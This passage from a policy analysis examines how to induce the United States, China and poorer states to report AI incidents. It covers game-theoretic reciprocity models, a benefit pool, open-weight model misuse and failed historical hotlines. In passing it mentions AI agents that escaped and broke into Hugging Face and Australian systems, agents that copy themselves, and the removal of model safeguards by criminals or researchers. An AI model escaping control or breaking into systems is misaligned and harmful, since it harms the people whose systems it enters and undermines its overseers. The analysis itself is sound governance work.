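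IAPS has also proposed a standing dialogue around such a channel. As Godek and Elmgren describe it, officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures and regularly share information about risks and domestic rules. They argue that the United States and China have kept up dialogues on shared risks when meetings were regular and the scope was narrow.

#### The case against paying

Elmgren and Koh expect American officials to worry that China will demand concessions for taking part, as they say it has done with earlier bilateral mechanisms. This is the main argument against offering incentives. If Washington offered licences for rented chips in return for joining, Beijing would have a reason to look reluctant even if it wanted the channel for its own safety. It could ask again at each renewal, and suspend the channel whenever it wanted something else. Incentives might therefore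 secure China's signature but make the channel less dependable.

Researchers writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, likewise argue that exchanges on AI risk should not be a negotiation in which one side gives something up, and they would keep talks on export controls separate.

Elmgren and Koh's own answer to the danger of Chinese demands is "roughly symmetric risk perception". If both governments believe the channel protects them, neither gains by withholding it. This only works if both already fear accidents at home. A government that thinks AI accidents mostly happen to the other country will see its own warnings as a favour and expect something in return.

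Both sides show signs of concern. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control". In the United States, Elmgren and Koh credit Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model with prompting an executive order to strengthen oversight of frontier models. But Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", VOA reported, and said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. Chinese and American experts see some of the same dangers. One scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and included communication about incidents among the few realistic subjects for cooperation.

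### When an exchange of warnings lasts

Suppose that the United States and China each have one incident a year that the other would want to hear about. Four quantities determine whether they will keep warning each other:

- c is what a report costs the country that sends it.
- b is what the other country's report is worth to the country that receives it.
- d is how much a benefit next year counts compared with the same benefit now, from 0 to 1.
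- q is the chance that the other side discovers a silence.

If both report, each gains b − c every year. A country that keeps one incident quiet saves c immediately and still receives that year's warning from the other side. But with probability q the other side finds out and never sends another warning. The country then loses b − c in every later year, and all those losses together are worth d(b − c)/(1 − d) today. Silence doesn't pay if the saving is no larger than the expected loss:

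c ≤ q × d(b − c)/(1 − d), which is the same as c(1 − d) ≤ q·d·(b − c)

Suppose b is 50 and c is 30, in invented units, and d is 0.8. Each country gains 50 − 30 = 20 a year from the exchange, so the future exchange is worth 0.8 × 20/0.2, or 80. The expected loss from silence is 80q. This has to be at least c, so q must be at least 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. The table shows how this minimum changes with b, c and d.

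| Value of a warning (b) | Cost of a report (c) | Weight on the future (d) | Smallest chance of discovery that keeps the exchange going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.8 | 17% |
| 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 50 | 30 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 35 | 30 | 0.8 | Impossible |

Reciprocity, like rewards for reporting, still depends on detecting concealed incidents. In the earlier model of a government's decision, losing the other side's warnings would be part of K, the penalty for concealment. The exchange model leaves out the embarrassment of exposure, which would make concealment less attractive and lower the necessary q.

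In the model, if the channel protected company secrets well enough to cut c, the burden of reporting, from 30 to 20, the chance of discovery needed to induce a report would fall by more than half. That is a reason to agree with Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who told VOA that the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

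The weight on the future, d, also depends on the chance that the channel will still exist next year. If there were a one in ten chance each year that a trade dispute or an election would end it, d would fall from 0.8 to 0.72 and the necessary q would rise to 58 per cent. The Geneva dialogue lasted less than a year, so the risk may be higher than one in ten.

#### Grave incidents

The threat of losing a future exchange worth 80 can only deter a country from hiding an incident if it would lose less than 80 by admitting it. If only half of all concealed incidents came out, the limit would fall to 40. A government that would lose 300 by admitting the theft of a frontier model would stay silent and risk discovery. Reciprocity would therefore have as much difficulty as payment in getting countries to report serious incidents.

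The exchange may be worth more than these figures imply. A country that receives 50 a year on average might be counting on one warning in twenty years that would save a power grid, and fear of missing it could outweigh a large embarrassment. Whether officials think this way again depends on how seriously they take the danger.

#### Unequal partners

Now suppose that American warnings are worth only 35 to China, while Chinese warnings are worth 50 to the United States. China gains just 5 a year, and would hide its incidents even if the United States discovered every one. The United States could change this by giving China a standing benefit, provided the chance of discovery is high enough. If that chance were 75 per cent, each country would need to gain at least 10 a year to keep reporting, and a benefit worth between 5 and 10 would keep both sending warnings. If the chance were only 50 per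 cent, each would need to gain 15. China would then need a benefit of at least 10, but the United States could give only 5 before it, too, preferred to hide its incidents.

These figures only partly rebut the argument against payment. A standing benefit can keep an exchange from failing when the governments fear AI unequally, but only if detection is already good and the giver loses about as much by providing the benefit as the recipient gains. Washington would probably lose more than that by renting out compute, because doing so strengthens a rival.

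The inequality could equally run the other way. OpenAI's agents made the best-known escapes of 2026, at Hugging Face and in Australia, so Washington might at first send several warnings for each one it received, and then complain that China was getting the better deal even though Beijing had hidden nothing.

#### Silence that is not concealment

In the model, a country stops sending warnings when it discovers that the other did not report an incident, but the other government may not have known about it. If the Medicare breach had happened in China without Washington's knowledge, Beijing could have taken Washington's silence for bad faith and closed the channel. A more forgiving rule, such as pausing the exchange until the silent government explains itself, would avoid some needless breakdowns but also weaken the penalty for real concealment. This gives both countries another reason to adopt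 domestic reporting laws, because a government that is certain to receive reports cannot plead ignorance.

### Which incidents the channel should carry

Experts who spoke to VOA implicitly disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh's definition is closer to Chan's view, because it requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

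Triolo's trigger would have covered an incident in China equivalent to the Medicare breach, but the narrower definitions would not have required anyone to send a warning.

The model gives some support to the lower threshold. Suppose the two countries exchanged minor warnings every month instead of serious ones every year, with costs and benefits in the same proportion. A benefit next month counts almost as much as one today, so d would be about 0.98, and a 3 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to sustain the exchange. Frequent minor reports would also give staff on both sides the practice that Elmgren and Koh want. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing.

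Too many trivial alerts could bury an urgent one, a risk the Frontier Model Forum also sees in company reports. Two levels of alert would probably work better, with a weekly or monthly list of small break-ins and an immediate call about anything still spreading. Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at its existing AI safety institutions. Those staff could sort the urgent incidents from the minor ones.

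Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She wants both countries' leaders to be told quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Her distinction is also useful for reciprocity, because a government loses little by reporting that criminals have misused a model but more by reporting a company's own accidents. Warnings about criminal misuse could therefore start first.

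### Unanswered hotlines

The two countries have had emergency lines before, but Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in two crises. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called a mistake. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died.

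In 1999 and 2001, the difficulty was getting China to listen. Beijing was angry, and refusing to talk was one way to show it. The reciprocity model does not describe this failure because it assumes that governments are reluctant to report. Rewarding the United States for reporting would not have helped, and it would have been strange to offer China a reward for taking the calls in 1999, when its embassy had just been bombed.

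China later behaved similarly. It left the Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two militaries, unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China did not formally suspend the line, but it cancelled several related military dialogues after the Pelosi visit. Calls on the line also need 48 hours' notice, and by then an escaped AI agent could have copied itself many times.

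A deeper reason for the pattern may be how China views such talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the earlier AI talks as a pillar of the wider relationship, much like its climate dialogues, while the United States treated them as a specialised way to manage risk. A government that values talks partly as a sign of good relations has a reason to stop them when relations are bad, which is when an AI incident would be most dangerous.

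An AI channel could still do better than the old hotlines. After the Belgrade bombing, nothing an American caller said could have limited the damage, so Beijing lost little by not answering. A warning about an AI agent in the networks of Shanghai's hospitals would include addresses that Chinese engineers could block at once, and ignoring it would hurt Chinese patients. Written alerts would also help, because technical staff can act on them even while their leaders refuse to speak to Washington. Putting civilians in charge of the channel is less certain to help, since the hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 was meant for the two leaderships rather than the armed forces.

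Recent military contacts are mildly encouraging. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), officials from both countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, only two days after the new limits on rented chips. In 2022 Beijing cancelled such meetings over a visit to Taiwan. The chip limits are a smaller provocation, however, and a planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it.

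Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

### Countries outside the exchange

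A channel between two governments does nothing directly for the others. If the agent reached Portugal instead of Shanghai, Washington would have no reason to use the channel, and if Beijing learned of the break-in first, it would have no duty to tell Lisbon. Elmgren and Koh leave room for more members later, but reciprocity gives the leading states little reason to admit them. If a Portuguese warning were worth 25 to the United States on average, and sending Portugal a report meant a loss of 30, the exchange would leave Washington worse off even if Portugal reported everything. Portugal would need either to reduce that loss, for instance by promising confidentiality, or to have information that Washington valued more.

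## Inducing other states to report incidents with deployed and open-weight models

Compute and technical assistance would do little to induce the United States to report AI incidents, but they could persuade a non-frontier state to do so. A model that people use or download abroad can first fail, or first be used in a crime, in a country that has never built one. A bank or hospital there may learn of the harm before the developer does, while the country lacks the chips and specialists to investigate it, much as Indonesia had bird flu samples but lacked vaccine.

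### Why open-weight models depend on local reports

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and correct a fault for every customer at once, but it still misses some harm. If a clinic in Kenya used such a model to identify urgent patients and the model regularly overlooked signs of sepsis, the clinic would have evidence that something was wrong, but the developer's logs would contain only ordinary questions and confident answers.

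The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what users do with their own copies. It also cannot trace misuse to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes some of the strongest open models. A fix reaches only the users who install it. Nobody can withdraw every copy, because people may have stored the model or posted it elsewhere, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Users of Hugging Face download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

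Users can also weaken a model's safeguards accidentally, since further training on harmless data sometimes erodes them, and criminals weaken them deliberately. Many criminals lack the hardware and skill to run and alter the largest open models, but one capable group can publish an altered version for others to download.

A report from the place where the harm occurs may therefore be the only direct signal. Tse and colleagues list indirect signals, such as abuse of similar closed models and checks on altered versions that people publish. These would probably not reveal a version that a gang kept on its own server. The EU's duty to report serious incidents covers the most capable open models, but their makers can report only the incidents they hear about.

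Open models are close enough to the frontier for such incidents to be serious. According to Epoch AI, they lag by four months on average, which is about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a longer lag in hacking, of six to seven months in October. Britain's AISI measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for earlier open models. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they do not show that the lag grew between July and October. AISI also reported that in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. At a lag of six or seven months, open models would reach that level around the end of the year.

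Many of the leading open models are Chinese, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, although OpenAI and Meta publish open models too. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads Epoch AI's hacking index for open models. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June, according to CAISI, which also found that its safeguards do not stop it from helping to develop attacks on software. China would therefore be the home state in many open-weight incidents, but the Chinese government might know no more about them than anyone else. The US review would not help much either, because the voluntary White House framework checks certain closed models for hacking risks but reportedly leaves out open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

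### One exchange, step by step

In a hypothetical case in Kenya, a gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to find a flaw in software that several mobile-payment companies share. The gang then empties thousands of accounts. Kenyan police arrest a suspect and get into his rented server, which holds the altered model and its logs, neither of which the Chinese developer has.

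Kenya has already signed an agreement with a pool, an office that governments and AI developers fund and that accepts reports at any hour. The exchange could run like this:

| Time since investigators suspected AI | What Kenya sends | What Kenya gets |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The attackers' network addresses, the flaw they used and a digital fingerprint of the model's files | A call with specialists and any matching reports from other states |
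| Three days | The server's logs, without customers' details | A small response team and access to a restricted model that finds flaws in software |
| Two weeks | A sealed copy of the altered model | Processors and test methods, so that Kenyan staff can examine the model themselves |
| Two months | A short account of what happened | Test results from other members and a year of their warnings |

The reporting period starts when investigators suspect an AI model was involved, not when the break-in happens, so a country still gains by reporting an old incident it has just discovered. The first message can be incomplete, and the later stages allow time for thorough analysis. The Frontier Model Forum advised a US government workshop in May 2026 against deadlines too short for such analysis.

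Other states need the first message most, because they can block the addresses and check whether their own payment companies use the same software. Platforms such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope could look for published copies of the model. The fingerprint would find only identical files. Researchers are developing ways to infer which original model an altered version came from, though a determined gang could defeat these methods. The developer could not recall the model, but it could warn its users and try to train the weakness out of the next version.

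The pool should send urgent security fixes to every country at risk, including those that never report anything, and keep its other benefits for countries that report incidents. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. A country that received a fix a week after its neighbours could therefore be in more danger than before.

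The logs and the altered model, unlike a list of addresses, are too large and detailed for Kenya to give away by accident. Kenya can withhold them until the pool provides what it promised, as a country could with virus samples.

#### What it costs and who pays

The processors would be fairly cheap. Using 64 of them for 30 days would cost about $138,000, at the roughly $3 an hour that each one cost OpenAI in the search of its old logs. Three specialists for two weeks, at an assumed $2,000 a day each, would add $84,000. Fifty such incidents a year would cost about $11 million, roughly what OpenAI's log search cost every three weeks.

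Developers could pay most of this in proportion to their revenue, much as vaccine makers fund the influenza network, because they would learn from the reports about faults they would otherwise miss. Rich non-frontier states could pay the rest, because the warnings would protect their banks. However, companies that give their models away may have little revenue, so American developers of closed models would end up paying for many incidents with Chinese open models, and they would probably object.

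In the earlier model, Kenya would need little beyond the help itself. Because no Kenyan company built the AI model, we can set R, the loss from reporting, at 40, and K, the extra loss if others discover a concealed incident, at 20. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent and the pool's help is worth 25, the smallest payment that would induce Kenya to report is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 20 − 25, or 3, compared with 45 for the United States in the original example.

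#### Keeping the benefit from disappearing

Access to a restricted American model depends on the US government as well as the company. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though this is a business blog's account and needs some caution. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost the access to Mythos 5 that it had received only 11 days earlier. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so the suspension evidently did not last for everyone. But a contract with Anthropic would not have preserved ENISA's access, because the company had to obey the order.

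To protect Kenya, the pool could hold money in advance, arrange access to models from more than one country, and state in its rules that an honest report is never grounds for ending a benefit. It could also supply open-weight models for Kenya to run on its own machines. These would be weaker than the best closed models, but no government could switch them off, which makes them a dependable benefit even though it also makes them hard to police. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

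### What existed in 2026

No scheme operating in 2026 appears to tie benefits to incident reports, although several contain part of the bargain.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has designed a common form for incident reports. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets each country decide how to respond. A pool could adopt the form to make Kenyan and Japanese reports comparable, but the framework gives governments no reward for filling it in.

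The international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, has some of the expertise a response team would need. Its members, which include the United States, the UK, the EU and Kenya, compare methods and have tested models jointly. China is not a member, and nothing in the network's public aims makes membership depend on reporting incidents. The members could still run a response team, and through Kenya at least one African government already has contacts in the network.

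United Nations plans concentrate on the benefits. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the secretary-general, called in February 2026 for a fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. He said the $3 billion target was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the text of his speech in the Daily Tribune (2026). Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarised an earlier UN report, which sorted countries into five levels of AI maturity and suggested that a fund should guarantee all of them a minimum of skills, compute, data and models. Neither the summary nor the speech links the money to reporting. The pool's $11 million would be less than half of 1 per cent of the proposed fund, so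 a reporting condition would be easy to finance if the fund existed.

Governments could discuss such a condition at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) notes that the forum's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. A small group of willing states could probably start sooner.

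AI companies already give some defenders access to restricted models. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software, and by its count they found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the company then added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, on condition that they meet its security requirements. OpenAI has offered a hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the European Commission and to defenders whose identity it has verified, according to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) by Chatham House, a British think tank. Chatham House adds that most other governments and central banks had no access and could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

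A reporting condition would fit these programmes fairly easily, since the companies already vet members and can end access. The companies would also benefit, because they want to know how criminals use rival models. But a company has less reason to reward reports about its own failures, so it should not decide which reports deserve a benefit. Dennis and colleagues regard defensive tools as safer to share than most other benefits, which is another reason to begin with those tools.

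### Conditional access as an alternative to restriction

Governments could also try to prevent incidents by limiting who may download strong models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that this can move the danger to places where nobody can see it. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes from the viewpoint of countries without much compute. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs, the processors that AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world has 52. For most countries, downloading a model trained by someone else is one of the few ways to have an AI system under their own control. If they lose that option, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and suppliers outside Western rules.

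This matters for reporting because a hospital that uses a forbidden model has a strong reason to keep quiet when the model fails. The evidence that restrictions have such effects is only suggestive. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited AI tools. People do evade rules, but neither example measures what happens when a government restricts open-weight models.

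Gomes proposes conditional access instead, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. In Gomes's plan, new AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its functions. Development banks and other funds would help poorer countries buy these chips for services such as health care, and regional bodies such as the African Union would verify compliance.

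Incident reporting is a small part of the proposal, one of several safeguards against large-scale misuse. The proposal's penalties might even discourage reports, because a credible report of forbidden use could bring closer scrutiny, and a country could lose its access to compute after repeated violations. A Kenyan official who reported the gang's server might therefore prompt an inspection of Kenya's own data centres. The authority could avoid this by promising not to use a country's own report against it, as Australia plans to do for companies.

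The chips would also help little with the Kenyan case, because they can record how much computing a customer used but not that the customer was robbing payment accounts. Removing safeguards takes so little computing that a limit on large training runs would not catch it. In an experiment that Gomes describes, researchers removed them from one of OpenAI's closed models with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Gomes accepts that older chips would stay outside the system for years, and that governments could abuse the controls for censorship or political pressure. A country that feared a remote off switch might choose chips without one, leaving its incidents as hard to see as before.

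Conditional access is better suited to rules that a machine can check. People have to notice and explain incidents, so direct help after a report seems a better way to encourage reporting.

### Where the exchange could fail

#### Weak detection

A government cannot trade an incident report for compute or technical assistance if nobody has recognised the incident. Kenyan police, for example, might see an unusually skilful fraud without realising that AI was involved. Robert Opp, the chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, told a UN meeting that AI was already entering countries through procurement and vendors faster than institutions could keep up (United Nations, 2026).

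If poorer states recognised 10 per cent of AI incidents and reported half of those, other states would hear of 5 per cent. A payment that persuaded them to report every incident they recognised would raise that share to 10 per cent. Recognising 40 per cent of incidents and still reporting half would raise it to 20 per cent. The pool should therefore give members monitoring tools and training before any incident, without requiring reports in return. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns governments not to treat reporting rules as a substitute for the ability to respond.

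#### Unclear attribution

Even when investigators suspect AI, they may not know which model the attacker used or who is to blame. Users of open-weight models can remove the hidden watermarks that identify AI-generated text or images. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for a model that someone has altered after release. The developer can claim that its original version would have refused the attacker's request.

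The pool should reward states for sharing evidence promptly, whatever that evidence later shows. If it rewarded only proven AI incidents, Kenya would wait for proof before reporting, and the warning would come too late. Some governments would then describe ordinary hacking as an AI incident to get help. This is tolerable because a response team is of little use to a country that hasn't been hacked.

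#### Fear of losing access or investment

Kenya might depend on the country whose model it reports on. In the earlier example, R was 40 and a payment of 3 was enough. If Kenyan ministers also feared losing Chinese loans or data centres worth 60 to them, R would rise to 100 and the necessary payment to 51, about as much as a frontier state needs.

Some AI financing makes this conflict likely. The United Arab Emirates has a $1 billion initiative for AI projects in Africa, through which its export finance office can lend directly to governments that buy from UAE companies. Officials said in November that more than 10 per cent of the money was in use, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The article mentions no duty to report failures, and a ministry that owes money to its supplier's government may hesitate to complain about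 the product. Lenders could cheaply reduce this hesitation by stating in each loan that an incident report is not a reason to change its terms. The pool could also keep the reporting country's name secret, though this would not work if only one country had suffered the attack.

Developing countries might also resent a scheme that treats them as informants. At the UN in September, the Congolese foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, said that such countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology from elsewhere, or merely receive standards others had written (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). Giving them seats on the pool's board, with a vote on what counts as an incident and who gets help, would partly address this complaint.

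#### Rivalry between suppliers

The United States and China both want other countries to use their AI. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). If each power ran its own reporting scheme, Washington would reward reports about Chinese models and Beijing would reward reports about American ones. A country such as Kenya might gain from the competition, but its reports would look like propaganda for whichever side had rewarded them. A country that had joined one camp would be reluctant to embarrass its sponsor, so each scheme would receive the fewest reports about its own sponsor's models.

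A pool could offer the same benefit whichever country's model was involved, and send the technical facts to the developer and every member at the same time. Chinese developers would benefit too, since Z.ai, for example, would learn from Kenya's logs how criminals had altered its model. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, and it could reserve some places in such tests for institutes in countries that report incidents. This could start without Washington and Beijing trusting each other, since each would be dealing with Kenya.
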